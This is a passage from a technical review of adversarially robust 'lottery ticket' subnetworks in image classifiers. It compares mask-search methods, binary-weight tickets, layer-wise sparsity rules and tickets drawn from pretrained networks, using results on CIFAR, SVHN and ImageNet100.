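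The bound is also loose compared with the effect of an attack. Suppose α = 0, a perfect match at initialization, and Cε = 0.05. The bound still allows the two networks' outputs to differ by 8Cε = 0.4 on a typical clean image. Shi and colleagues show in their proof that an attack can move either network's output by at most 2Cε, here 0.1, so the dense network is safe on any image where its clean margin exceeds 0.2. Guaranteeing that the sparse network is also safe would require a dense margin of more than 1.0, because the difference between the networks could reduce the margin by 0.8 and an attack could reduce it by another 0.2. The theorem supports the idea of matching the two networks' training, but the evidence that the tickets are robust comes from the experiments.

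### Experiments with adversarial winning tickets

Shi and colleagues tested their tickets with 100-step PGD. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and a small fully connected network, they compared their tickets with those Cosentino and colleagues found by iterative magnitude pruning. The dense network reached 98.96% natural accuracy and 91.1% robust accuracy.

| Remaining ratio | Natural accuracy, iterative pruning (%) | Natural accuracy, adversarial winning ticket (%) | Robust accuracy, iterative pruning (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial winning ticket (%) |
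|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 98.07 | 99.13 | 60.14 | 91.21 |
| 16.9% | 97.73 | 96.58 | 59.91 | 89.30 |
| 8.7% | 97.20 | 94.48 | 57.60 | 87.51 |
| 3.6% | 95.58 | 91.74 | 48.81 | 83.60 |
| 1.8% | 92.67 | 87.69 | 38.23 | 78.66 |

With about half the weights, the new ticket matches the dense network in natural and robust accuracy. With 1.8% of the weights, its robust accuracy is 40 points higher than the older ticket's and its natural accuracy is five points lower. But the older tickets lose 31 points of robust accuracy, compared with the dense network, when only half the weights are removed. Adversarially trained networks usually tolerate much more pruning than that, so differences in training or testing probably account for part of the gap between the new and older tickets.

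A convolutional network on MNIST did better, reaching about 98% natural and 96% robust accuracy with 3% of its weights. With 1%, its robust accuracy was still higher than that of a random mask that kept 3%. The mask therefore contains useful information, although some of it could be just how many weights to keep in each layer, as in the random masks with a calculated share of weights for each layer.

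Shi and colleagues also constructed a problem in which sparsity should help. A linear classifier has to distinguish two classes of points in 100 dimensions that differ only in their first coordinate. The robust accuracy follows from a formula, and the reported values correspond to a perturbation of Euclidean length 2. Adversarial training of all 100 weights gave 99.5% natural and 82.3% robust accuracy. A ticket with ten weights had the same natural accuracy and 83.8% robust accuracy, close to the best possible classifier's 84.3%. The other coordinates contain only noise, and any weight on them gives an attacker another way to change the classifier's output.

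The kernel takes more computation for larger networks. For a batch of 64 images and ten classes, it has 640 × 640 entries, each a product of two gradients over all the weights. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues computed only the 640 diagonal entries. At ε = 8, the tickets' robust accuracy was 46.68% at 90% sparsity and 45.87% at 95%. They do not give natural accuracies for these tickets.

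They compare these results with VGG-16 tickets that Wang and colleagues found by iterative pruning, but their table swaps the older tickets' two robust accuracies, which should be 45.15% at 90% sparsity and 40.10% at 95%. With this corrected, the new tickets' robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher at 90% sparsity and 5.8 points higher at 95%, so the advantage grows with sparsity, as it did on MNIST. Without natural accuracies, we can't tell whether the new tickets again make more errors on clean images.

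### Newer ways to search for a mask

Since robust subnetworks have been proved to exist, the main practical problem is finding them, and methods from 2025 and 2026 change the search in different ways. Edge-popup requires the user to set the fraction of weights to keep in each layer, and its straight-through estimator gives only approximate gradients for the scores.

Christopherson and colleagues deal with the remaining ratio through double-scoring, which adds as many imaginary weights to each layer as it has real ones. The imaginary weights are all zero but have their own scores. In a layer of four real weights, the search keeps the weights with the four highest of the eight scores. If three of those are imaginary, only one real weight survives. Every mask is therefore possible, and the number of real weights kept can vary between layers and during the search. The imaginary weights never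 affect the output, so their scores receive no gradient and serve only as a threshold for the real ones. To reach high sparsity, the user still sets one overall ratio for the enlarged layers.

Double-scoring is mainly more convenient than edge-popup because it avoids a sweep over layer ratios. On FashionMNIST, at an actual sparsity of 90.0%, double-scoring reached 78.0% natural accuracy and edge-popup reached 77.7%. On CIFAR-10, double-scoring reached 46.7% and edge-popup 46.2% at about 84% sparsity, but edge-popup was a point better at about 91%. Edge-popup's natural accuracy on FashionMNIST ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% as the researchers varied its layer ratios. Avoiding the sweep could be useful for robust tickets, whose best ratios differ from those of natural tickets, but these experiments measured accuracy only on clean images.

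Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replace the estimator. They multiply each fixed weight by a gate

$$z=\max\big(0,\min(1,\;\mu+\xi)\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\,0.5^2)$$

where training adjusts μ and draws new noise ξ at each step. During the search a gate can take values between 0 and 1, so gradients reach μ without an estimator that pretends a jump is smooth. A penalty on the probability that the gate is open, which is Φ(μ/0.5) with Φ the normal distribution function, pushes the network towards sparsity. At the starting value μ = 0.5 this probability is 84%, and at μ = −0.5 it is 16%. After training, the mask keeps the weights with μ above zero.

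With a random Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the gates gave 88% natural accuracy at 90.5% sparsity. Tsayag and Lindenbaum compare this with edge-popup's 88% at 50% sparsity, but they do not show edge-popup at 90%. A random vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, reached 76% at 90% sparsity. Tsayag and Lindenbaum did not test the tickets against adversarial examples, and by "robustness" they mean finding tickets in smaller starting networks. Anyone adapting the method for adversarial robustness would have to decide how to attack a network whose gates change at random at every step.

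*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), by Arora and Teuscher, studies tickets that need training. Their method gives each weight a probability of being kept, replaces the random choice to keep or remove it with a smooth approximation, and automatically adjusts the penalty on kept weights to reach the target sparsity. The search holds the weights fixed at their values from shortly after the start of training and looks for a mask that keeps the sparse network's predictions close to the dense network's. They then train the ticket in the ordinary way.

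For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 99.3% sparsity, this method gave 74.0% natural accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while iterative pruning with rewinding to an early stage of training gave 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. At 98.6% sparsity, iterative pruning was still better, at 80.9% against 80.3%, but it used almost ten times as many epochs. The objective resembles the first term of Shi and colleagues' objective, except that they compare the two networks on attacked images. Using attacked images here too would be a natural way to search for robust tickets without computing a kernel, but the comparisons above cover only natural accuracy.

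## Robust subnetworks with weights fixed at plus or minus one

Fu and colleagues got their best robust scratch tickets from an initialization in which all the weights of a layer have the same size and differ only in sign. At NeurIPS 2022, Liu and colleagues went further and set every weight in the network to +1 or −1. They searched for the mask with the same adversarial version of edge-popup, using PGD-10 as the attack, but changed how the search divides the surviving weights between layers and added a normalization layer at the network's output. With 1% of the weights of a ResNet-34, their tickets came close to a dense adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but fell far short of the dense network on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

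### Weight size, predicted labels and the loss

Batch normalization takes each channel's signal a, subtracts its mean μ over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation s. If someone multiplies all the weights of the layer before it by a positive number α, the signal, the mean and the standard deviation all grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{\alpha a-\alpha\mu}{\alpha s}=\frac{a-\mu}{s}$$

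The next layer's input is therefore unchanged. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, normalization follows every convolutional layer and has no learned rescaling that could reintroduce α. No normalization follows the final fully connected layer, which produces the class scores, but this layer has no bias terms, so multiplying its weights by α multiplies every score by α and leaves the highest score highest. Two networks with the same mask and signs, one with scaled weights and one with weights of ±1, therefore give every image the same label.

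The loss does depend on α, because cross-entropy first turns the scores oᵢ into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(oᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(oⱼ). The gradient of the loss at oᵢ is pᵢ for a wrong class and pᵢ − 1 for the correct one. For a final layer with 512 inputs, the signed Kaiming constant is √(2/512) = 1/16, so replacing it with ±1 makes every score 16 times larger. The table shows the effect for two classes. The gradient passed down is the gradient at the scores times the weights, measured in units of the original weight size.

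| | Original weights | Weights 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Image A: lead of the correct class | 0.5 | 8 |
| Image A: probability of the correct class | 0.62 | 0.9997 |
| Image A: gradient passed down | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Image B: lead of the correct class | −0.5 | −8 |
| Image B: probability of the correct class | 0.38 | 0.0003 |
| Image B: gradient passed down | 0.62 | 16 |

Both images influence the search to a similar degree with the original weights. With the larger weights, the correctly classified image has almost no influence, and the misclassified one produces a gradient about 3,000 times larger. A single learning rate can hardly work for both.

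To fix this, Liu and colleagues add one more batch normalization layer between the scores and the loss. The layer divides each class's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the factor of 16 from the loss. During backpropagation, the division by 16 cancels the effect of the larger weights, so the earlier layers receive the same gradient as before. Since each class has its own mean and standard deviation, the extra layer can also change which class scores highest, so it must remain part of the classifier after the search.

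Liu and colleagues tested the extra layer on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 at 99% sparsity. Edge-popup starts by giving each weight a random score, drawn here from the range −a to a. At a = 0.01, the layer raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack (ε = 8) from 39.96% to 44.88%. Over four values of a from 0.001 to 1, robust accuracy varied between 31.04% and 41.01% without the layer and only between 44.41% and 45.06% with it. They give no natural accuracies for these tests.

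The layer helped networks with signed Kaiming constant weights just as much, raising robust accuracy from 39.62% to 45.01%, although those weights were supposed to have a suitable scale already. A likely reason is that the paper's version of the constant is divided by the square root of the fraction of weights kept, so it grows with sparsity. At 99% sparsity it is ten times larger, or 0.625 for 512 inputs, which is not far from 1.

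Once normalization follows every layer, the two initializations should make no difference to the search. The gradient for a weight's score contains the weight itself, which grows by a factor of α, and the gradient from above, which shrinks by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. The results at the best setting agree with this (45.01% and 45.06%). But when every layer kept the same share of its weights, the signed Kaiming constant gave 39.32% and ±1 gave 30.62%. This gap can only come from the different ranges of the starting scores or from chance, so single runs at a poorly chosen setting are weak evidence of which initialization is better.

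### Dividing the surviving weights between layers

An equal share for every layer gives the largest number of possible masks, but at high sparsity it leaves small layers with almost nothing. Liu and colleagues considered a rule at the opposite extreme, which keeps the same number of weights in every layer. It comes from counting paths. A signal travels from input to output through one surviving weight per layer, so if layer i keeps mᵢ weights, the number of paths is at most the product of all the mᵢ. Suppose layer j keeps at least two fewer weights than layer k. Moving one weight from k to j changes their part of the product to

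$$(m_j+1)(m_k-1)=m_jm_k+(m_k-m_j-1)$$

which is larger than before. The product therefore reaches its maximum when all layers keep equal numbers, apart from layers too small to supply that many, which stay whole.

The adaptive rule lies between the extremes. It keeps weights in proportion to the layer's size nᵢ raised to a power p between 0 and 1, so mᵢ = c·nᵢᵖ for some constant c. The counts have to add up to the total allowed by the sparsity r, which fixes c and gives

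$$m_i=(1-r)\Big(\sum_j n_j\Big)\frac{n_i^{\,p}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,p}}$$

At p = 1 all layers keep the same fraction of their weights, and at p = 0 they keep the same number of weights. At 99% sparsity, a network with one layer of 1,000 weights and one of 100,000 keeps 1,010 weights in total. For p = 0.1, the layer sizes raised to the power p are 1,000^0.1 ≈ 2.00 and 100,000^0.1 ≈ 3.16, so the small layer gets 2.00/5.16, or about 39%, of the 1,010.

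| p | Kept in the small layer | Kept in the large layer | Greatest possible number of paths | Number of possible masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 2^8,200 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 918 | about 84,000 | about 2^8,000 |
| 0.1 | 391 | 619 | about 242,000 | about 2^6,400 |
| 0 | 505 | 505 | about 255,000 | about 2^5,600 |

Lowering p from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the path limit by 24, while the large layer still keeps more than 60% of the weights it had.

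The layer sizes in a real ResNet-34 are even more uneven. At 99% sparsity, p = 1 leaves only 51 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer, about five for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With p = 0.1, the rule keeps about 4,000 of them and all of the small first layer. It offsets these extra weights by keeping only about 7,300 (0.3%) of the 2.4 million weights in each of the largest layers.

Liu and colleagues ran the search for seven sparsities and seven values of p. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, as robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at ε = 8. They did not publish natural accuracies for this grid either.

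| p | 50% sparsity | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.85 | 43.23 | 42.13 | 41.12 | 34.57 | 20.56 |
| 0.8 | 28.90 | 41.51 | 43.64 | 43.88 | 39.12 | 28.07 |
| 0.1 | 4.35 | 15.03 | 28.12 | 42.65 | 44.88 | 33.09 |
| 0 | 2.16 | 6.86 | 23.01 | 41.61 | 44.60 | 34.97 |

The best value of p falls as sparsity rises, as expected from the argument. The search fails at the bottom left because, at 50% sparsity, p = 0 keeps 20 of the network's 37 weight layers whole. The search can only remove weights, so it cannot change these layers, and they act as fixed random transformations in the middle of the network.

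The rule also improves compression. The best result with equal shares was 43.23% at 80% sparsity, while p = 0.1 gave 44.88% at 99% sparsity, with a twentieth as many weights. However, Liu and colleagues used these test-set accuracies to choose the sparsity, p and a for their main comparison on the same test images, which slightly favours their CIFAR-10 result. They reused p = 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 without tuning it again.

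### Results at 99% sparsity

The main comparison uses ResNet-34 and AutoAttack. Full-precision networks store each weight as a 32-bit number. All the pruned networks keep 1% of their weights. One baseline is Flying Bird, the method of Chen and colleagues that removes and restores weights during adversarial training. HYDRA learns a score for each weight of an adversarially trained network, prunes by score and then trains the remaining weights further. Bayesian connectivity sampling draws the connections at random during training, and ATMC combines pruning with lower-precision weights in one optimization. The table gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

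| Network | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 4 | ImageNet100, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ±1 ticket | 76.59 / 45.06 | 60.16 / 34.83 | 58.94 / 33.04 |
| Dense, full precision | 80.99 / 43.26 | 61.48 / 36.63 | 78.98 / 53.92 |
| Dense, binary | 74.37 / 40.34 | 47.87 / 26.49 | 63.76 / 34.20 |
| Flying Bird, full precision | 79.29 / 45.86 | 62.12 / 35.91 | 66.66 / 37.70 |
| HYDRA, full precision | 75.31 / 42.73 | 55.92 / 33.00 | 67.76 / 43.18 |
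| Bayesian connectivity sampling, full precision | 74.75 / 43.51 | 53.82 / 31.85 | – |
| ATMC, full precision | 81.37 / 34.58 | 59.99 / 25.37 | 61.88 / 23.52 |
| Flying Bird, binary | 62.28 / 34.37 | 43.66 / 23.32 | 19.74 / 9.54 |
| HYDRA, binary | 62.09 / 29.28 | 45.96 / 23.60 | 33.18 / 18.22 |

Among the pruned binary networks, the untrained ticket is the most accurate in every comparison by a wide margin. The others were at a disadvantage, though, because Flying Bird and HYDRA train full-precision weights, and Liu and colleagues made them binary with an add-on that uses only the sign of each weight on the forward pass. The binary baselines in the table also lack the extra normalization layer, which raised binary Flying Bird to 37.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and binary HYDRA to 33.99%, still well below the ticket's 45.06%. For the dense binary network on CIFAR-100, the layer raised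 natural accuracy to 60.08% and robust accuracy to 32.98%, which cuts the ticket's lead in robust accuracy from eight points to two.

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that their method can beat full-precision networks on some datasets. Against the dense network, this holds only for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ticket is 1.8 points higher, but its natural accuracy there is 4.4 points lower. With the same number of weights, Flying Bird has higher natural and robust accuracy than the ticket on all three datasets, although its lead in robust accuracy is only about a point on the CIFAR datasets.

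That comparison leaves out storage, which is the main reason to want binary weights. The mask of a ResNet-34 ticket takes about 0.2 megabytes with ideal compression, and the signs of its 213,000 surviving weights take another 0.03. A full-precision network of the same sparsity needs a mask and 0.85 megabytes of weight values. The binary ticket takes up about a fifth of that space, and its robust accuracy is about a point lower. The dense full-precision network takes up 85 megabytes.

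On ImageNet100, however, the ticket is 20 points below the dense network in natural accuracy and 21 points below in robust accuracy. HYDRA, which keeps 1% of the weights but trains them at full precision, loses 11 points of robust accuracy compared with the dense network, and the ticket loses ten more. High sparsity and untrained binary weights thus seem to contribute about equally to the ticket's loss of robust accuracy on this dataset, at least with the one-step attacks that Liu and colleagues used to train every method there to save computation.

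They also tried a faster search on the CIFAR sets. It makes a single attack step per update but starts from the perturbation saved for the same image in the previous epoch, so the attack builds up over epochs. On CIFAR-10, it gave 81.63% natural accuracy, five points higher than the search with PGD-10, and 40.77% robust accuracy, four points lower. On CIFAR-100, it gave 63.73% natural and 34.45% robust accuracy, the latter only slightly lower than with PGD-10. The faster search is less attractive for a smaller network, since the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 ticket on CIFAR-10 fell from 39.65% to 30.86%. For ImageNet100, the paper lists the fast search separately with 30.94% natural and 33.04% robust accuracy. This must be a misprint, because robust accuracy counts only images that the network also gets right without an attack.

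### Testing the claim of parity

Liu and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to adversarial training of the dense network, which has 100 times as many weights. That comparison depends on the dense network's robust accuracy, which is low at 43.26%. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, a dense ResNet-18 with about half as many weights as that network reached 81.73% natural accuracy and 46.39% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε. Liu and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 reached only 41.50% robust accuracy. A dense ResNet-34 that matched the 46.39% would be more robust than their ticket.

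The appendix of Liu and colleagues has stronger evidence. They also trained the dense ResNet-34 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that gives up some natural accuracy for robustness. The network reached 49.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, four points more than the ticket. They do not report its natural accuracy, so part of the gain may have come from lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, TRADES gave 35.28%, slightly less than ordinary adversarial training. A mask search could also use the TRADES loss, but nobody has shown how that would affect the ticket.

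Differences in the training recipes do not obviously explain the weak baseline. Liu and colleagues trained the dense network for 400 epochs against PGD-10, the same length and attack as their mask search. They cut the dense network's learning rate to a tenth after 200 and 300 epochs, whereas the search used a cosine schedule. In both cases they kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set of 2% of the training images, which guards against robust overfitting. Fu and colleagues ran their mask search for 160 epochs against the weaker PGD-7 and do not describe the dense recipe separately. Either the learning-rate schedule suited Liu and colleagues' dense network badly or some unreported detail differs.

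The pruned baselines may have been trained for fewer epochs. Liu and colleagues write that they reduced Flying Bird and Bayesian connectivity sampling to 100 epochs, HYDRA to 110 and ATMC to 200. This comes right after their description of the faster ImageNet100 procedure, and they don't make clear whether it also applies to the CIFAR sets. If it does, Flying Bird beat the ticket on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the epochs. The ticket's 400 epochs with ten attack steps required 4,400 gradient computations per training image, more than three times as many as Fu and colleagues' search.

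The result also depends on the architecture. At 99% sparsity, the ResNet-18 ticket had 39.65% robust accuracy, compared with 41.50% for the dense network, and the ResNet-50 ticket had 42.72%, compared with 43.24%. The ticket beat the dense network only in ResNet-34, the architecture for which Liu and colleagues tuned the method. They did not repeat the main comparison with different random seeds. They argue that results vary little with the extra normalization layer. The ticket's results differed by at most 0.65 points across four starting ranges, which supports this claim for the ticket but not for the baselines. Sampling 10,000 test images adds an uncertainty of about half a point to each figure.

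The CIFAR-10 evidence therefore suggests that the subnetwork roughly matches a dense network trained with this particular recipe, but scores about four points below the best-trained dense network in the same paper. That is still a strong result for a network with only 1% of the weights, each stored in one bit and none of them trained.

A more modest test compares the ticket with a small dense network that has about as many weights. Liu and colleagues built one with the layout of a ResNet-34 but only 23 to 29 channels per layer, which gives it about 201,000 weights. With full-precision adversarial training, it reached 42.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points below the ticket, and 28.46% on CIFAR-100, six points below. Their main table has the correct label for this network but lists 38.81% and 27.68%, which are the results of a differently shaped one. The comparison agrees with the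 finding for robust scratch tickets that selecting from a large random network can beat training a small one. In ordinary use the small network may well be more practical, because any processor can run it at full speed.

### Structure in the masks and what it would take to gain speed

A mask that removes 99% of the weights cuts the arithmetic by almost as much in principle. For example, a dense full-precision convolution with 3 × 3 kernels and 128 input channels needs about 2,300 operations for each output value, half of them multiplications and half additions. At 99% sparsity, this drops to about 23. Weights of ±1 remove the multiplications, which leaves about 11.5. Normalization and activation add four operations in each case, so binary weights reduce the sparse layer's total by 43%, from 27 operations to 15.5. For running a whole ResNet-34, Liu and colleagues put the saving from binary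 weights at about 32%.

They also estimate savings of about 34% on the forward pass and 29% on the backward pass during the search, but the second figure is doubtful. In their formula for sparse layers, the computation for the score gradients falls with sparsity, although edge-popup computes these gradients for removed weights too. With this computation counted in full, binary weights save less than 1% of the backward pass in their example.

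Even the savings at inference require hardware that can skip individual weights. Removing whole filters would shrink the network directly, as Piras and colleagues point out in their survey, but it lowers accuracy more at the same sparsity.

The surviving weights are more clustered than they would be under a random mask. Liu and colleagues examined two consecutive layers in one block of the ResNet-34 ticket, and in the layers they show, about 40% of the channels have no surviving weights. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights and keeps about 5,900 of them, or 23 per channel on average. If the mask were random, a given channel would have about a one in ten billion chance of being empty. A few 3 × 3 kernels keep all nine weights, whereas a random mask would hardly ever leave more than three in one kernel.

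When the first layer produces no output on a channel, the second layer also generally keeps no weights that take input from it. The way edge-popup updates scores may explain this. If no weights feed a channel, its signal is zero, so the scores of the weights that would take input from it get no gradient, and the scores of the weights feeding a channel get none if no weights take input from it. A channel that is empty on both sides therefore tends to stay empty while the search improves the others. This mechanism doesn't depend on attacks, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in masks from clean images.

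Deleting the shared empty channels does not change the output, and it would cut the ordinary dense computation in those two layers by about 40%, a speedup of at most 1.7 times. In the remaining channels, only one weight in 60 is in the mask, and an ordinary processor would still multiply by the other 59 zeros. Channels at the end of a residual block are harder to delete, because the shortcut connection adds its own signal to them.

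More speed would require either a chip designed for sparse additions or a search that groups the surviving weights more tightly. Removing only whole channels had not worked for Fu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues' masks suggest that a search could drop many whole channels and still choose individual weights or kernels in the rest. They leave this to future work and report no running times for their tickets.

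## Robust subnetworks drawn from trained and pretrained networks

The weights in Liu and colleagues' binary tickets are random signs, so all information about the task is in the mask. The same mask search also works on a trained network, and *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* calls the result a robust trained ticket (RTT). A natural RTT comes from a naturally trained network and an adversarial RTT from an adversarially trained one. In both cases the search changes only the mask, whereas HYDRA, which partly inspired the search, also trains the surviving weights.

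### Random, fine-tuned and trained weights at equal sparsity

Fu and colleagues compared RTTs with robust scratch tickets (RSTs) at the same remaining ratios. They also used adversarial training to fine-tune each RST's weights after the search, starting either from the weights it already had or from newly drawn random ones.

| Subnetwork | Weights during the search | Weights after the search | Robust accuracy compared with the RST |
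|---|---|---|---|
| RST | random | unchanged | – |
| RST, fine-tuned from inherited weights | random | adversarially trained | 0.22 points lower to 3.52 points higher, with 1% to 20% remaining |
| RST, fine-tuned from fresh weights | random | redrawn, then adversarially trained | similar or lower, with 5% to 20% remaining |
| Natural RTT | naturally trained | unchanged | lower |
| Adversarial RTT | adversarially trained | unchanged | higher |

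Fine-tuning adds little because there was little left to gain. The ResNet-18 ticket with 20% of its weights was already within about two points of the dense adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. The small gain may still seem surprising, because fine-tuning can resize weights, while the search can only swap them in and out. Both use the same information, since edge-popup's score gradient for a weight in the mask is the weight's ordinary gradient multiplied by its value. Arora and Teuscher also remark that subnetworks found by edge-popup do not benefit from further fine-tuning, but the upper end of the range, 3.52 points, suggests that this is not quite true for robust tickets.

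Fine-tuning matters more when the mask keeps either nearly all of the weights or very few. When it keeps nearly all of them, an RST is almost the original random network, so training can improve it. At 1% remaining, even training from newly initialized weights did better than the RST in the large WideResNet-32, which still had enough weights to learn.

Fu and colleagues describe the advantage of inherited over fresh weights as another lottery ticket phenomenon, in which the RST has "won" a better initialization. But Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets begin training as inaccurate networks, whereas an RST begins fine-tuning as a working robust classifier, because the search has fitted the mask to its exact initial weights. Redrawing the weights destroys that classifier. The advantage of inherited weights may therefore be only a head start, and it does not show that the initial values are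 easier to train.

### Why natural training gives worse material than no training

Some natural RTTs are reasonably robust even though their dense parents have almost no robust accuracy. Removing weights can have this effect, as in the following example of a linear classifier. Suppose one strong feature adds 0.3 to the average margin and 100 weak features add 0.05 each, all with weights of size 1. The clean margin is 5.3. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 for each of the 101 weights, which leaves −4.8, so the attack succeeds. A mask that keeps only the strong feature has a clean margin of 0.3 and an attacked margin of 0.2. The mask makes the classifier robust by removing the weak features that the attacker exploited, without changing the remaining weight.

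It is harder to explain why natural RTTs are less robust than RSTs. Fu and colleagues report in their main text that RSTs had consistently higher robust and natural accuracy, but in their appendix they describe the natural accuracies as only comparable. The gap in robust accuracy was larger at ε = 12 and ε = 16 than at ε = 8.

They say this happens because natural training makes a network's internal features sensitive to noise. They took three dense ResNet-18s, one with random weights, one naturally trained and one adversarially trained, and fed each clean images and copies with random noise of magnitude ε. They then measured the normalized distance between the last convolutional layer's outputs for the clean and noisy images. The distances were large in the naturally trained network and small in the adversarially trained one.

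This fits the ranking of the tickets, but it is weak evidence for the cause. The measurement used dense networks, and a mask that removes most of the weights can change the features completely. Low sensitivity also doesn't imply robustness, since a network that ignores its input has a distance of zero but cannot tell classes apart. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack. For a linear function of 3,072 pixel values with weights of ±1, noise that moves each pixel by +ε or −ε at random typically changes the output by ε√3,072, or about 55ε, while an attacker who chooses every sign can change it by 3,072ε. Measuring the distance under PGD in the masked networks would test the explanation more directly.

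Weight sizes could also affect these comparisons. The RSTs use equal-sized weights (the signed Kaiming constant), which had given the best RSTs, whereas trained weights generally vary in size and many are close to zero. An RST drawn from normally distributed weights would therefore be a fairer control for a natural RTT. But weight sizes cannot fully explain the results, because adversarially trained weights also vary in size and gave the best tickets of all.

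Fu and colleagues show the accuracies of individual RTTs only as curves, but their average natural accuracies can be calculated from another experiment. For four ResNet-18 tickets with remaining ratios from 3% to 10%, the average on CIFAR-10 was 77.33% for adversarial RTTs and 75.34% for RSTs. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 51.19% and 48.40%, respectively. All four are four to nine points below the dense adversarially trained network.

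Adversarial RTTs from ResNet-18 were also more robust on CIFAR-10 than RSTs fine-tuned from inherited weights. For the RTTs, adversarial training updated all the weights before the mask search selected a subset, while for the fine-tuned RSTs the search came first and adversarial training updated only the selected weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training needs more weights than the final network keeps. Their result supports training the dense network first, but calling this necessary is too strong, because Flying Bird trains a sparse network throughout and nearly matched the dense network's robust accuracy. Flying Bird can, however, change which weights it trains.

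### Searching for a new task's mask in an old network

An adversarial RTT needs a full adversarial training run before its mask search, so it would be convenient to search one trained network for masks for many tasks. To test this, Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They replaced its last layer with a random one for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then searched for CIFAR-100 masks without changing the weights.

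At every remaining ratio, these transferred tickets had lower robust accuracy than both RSTs and adversarial RTTs from a network trained on CIFAR-100 itself. With 5% of the weights remaining, the transferred ticket was 1.68 points below the RST. Transfer between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the house-number dataset, gave similar results in both directions. RSTs on SVHN were up to 2.75 points more robust than tickets from a CIFAR-10 network.

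In these experiments, trained weights helped the mask search only when they came from training on the same task with the same adversarial objective. Weights trained on clean images, or against attacks on another dataset, were slightly worse than random ones. This favours RSTs for a device that stores many classifiers. But the differences are only a few points, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN are small datasets. Weights trained on a larger and more varied set of images might be more useful for a new task.

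### Tickets from networks pretrained on ImageNet

In transfer learning, a developer takes a network pretrained on a large dataset and trains it further on a smaller "downstream" task. In *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for subnetworks of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that transfer as well as the whole network. A double-win ticket must match the whole network's natural accuracy after natural training on the downstream task. After adversarial training on that task, it must match both the whole network's natural accuracy and its robust accuracy. "Match" means within one standard deviation over three runs.

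Chen and colleagues found the masks without downstream data, by running iterative magnitude pruning on ImageNet. Each round removed the smallest 20% of the surviving weights and reset the rest to their pretrained values. They then trained all the surviving weights on the downstream task, using PGD-10 at ε = 8 for adversarial training, and tested them against PGD-20 at the same ε. They repeated this for three kinds of pretraining. The table shows the highest sparsity at which they found a double-win ticket.

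| Pretraining on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 89.26% | 73.79% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 89.26% | 79.03% | 79.03% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 91.41% | 83.22% | 96.48% |

Adversarial pretraining with PGD gave the sparsest tickets on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.41% sparsity, compared with 89.26% for natural pretraining, a difference of one pruning round. On SVHN, no subnetwork of the naturally pretrained network qualified as a ticket.

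Chen and colleagues found that, starting from adversarially pretrained weights, pruning with natural training reached the same maximum sparsities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as pruning with adversarial training. One-shot pruning reached 89.26% and 79.03% respectively, each one round short of the iterative method. Eleven iterative rounds of 30 epochs add up to 330 epochs of ImageNet training, which is a lot of training for one more round of sparsity. Random masks qualified only up to 20% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100, so it matters which pretrained weights survive.

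The three kinds of pretraining led to very different masks. At 73.79% sparsity, two masks shared less than 20% of the weights that at least one of them kept. Two random masks of that sparsity would share about 15%, so there is little sign that every good ticket needs the same set of connections.

To check for gradient masking, Chen and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 tickets with adversarial examples built against a different robust network, because these examples do not depend on the tickets' gradients.

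| Sparsity | Robust accuracy, PGD-20, ε = 8 (%) | Accuracy under the transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 47.11 | 55.54 |
| 89.26% | 56.00 | 62.79 |
| 93.13% | 60.05 | 60.09 |
| 95.60% | 50.85 | 56.49 |

The sparse networks beat the dense one under both attacks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that this rules out gradient masking, but the row for 93.13% sparsity gives reason for doubt. An attack with full access to the network should do clearly better than a transferred one. It does so by six to eight points in the other rows, but at this sparsity the two are equal. The ticket's lead over the dense network is 12.9 points under PGD-20 and only 4.6 points under the transferred attack. PGD may have worked badly on this network, or the figure may be a misprint. AutoAttack could help settle this, but the paper does not use it.

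The dense network's robust accuracy of 47.11% is also low. In the same group's Robust Bird experiments, a much smaller dense ResNet-18 did better at its best checkpoint, before robust overfitting set in. Overfitting in the dense ResNet-50 could therefore explain part of the tickets' lead. The tickets at 93.13% and 95.60% sparsity beat the dense network's robust accuracy but exceed the 91.41% sparsity limit for double-win tickets, so their natural accuracy must have suffered.

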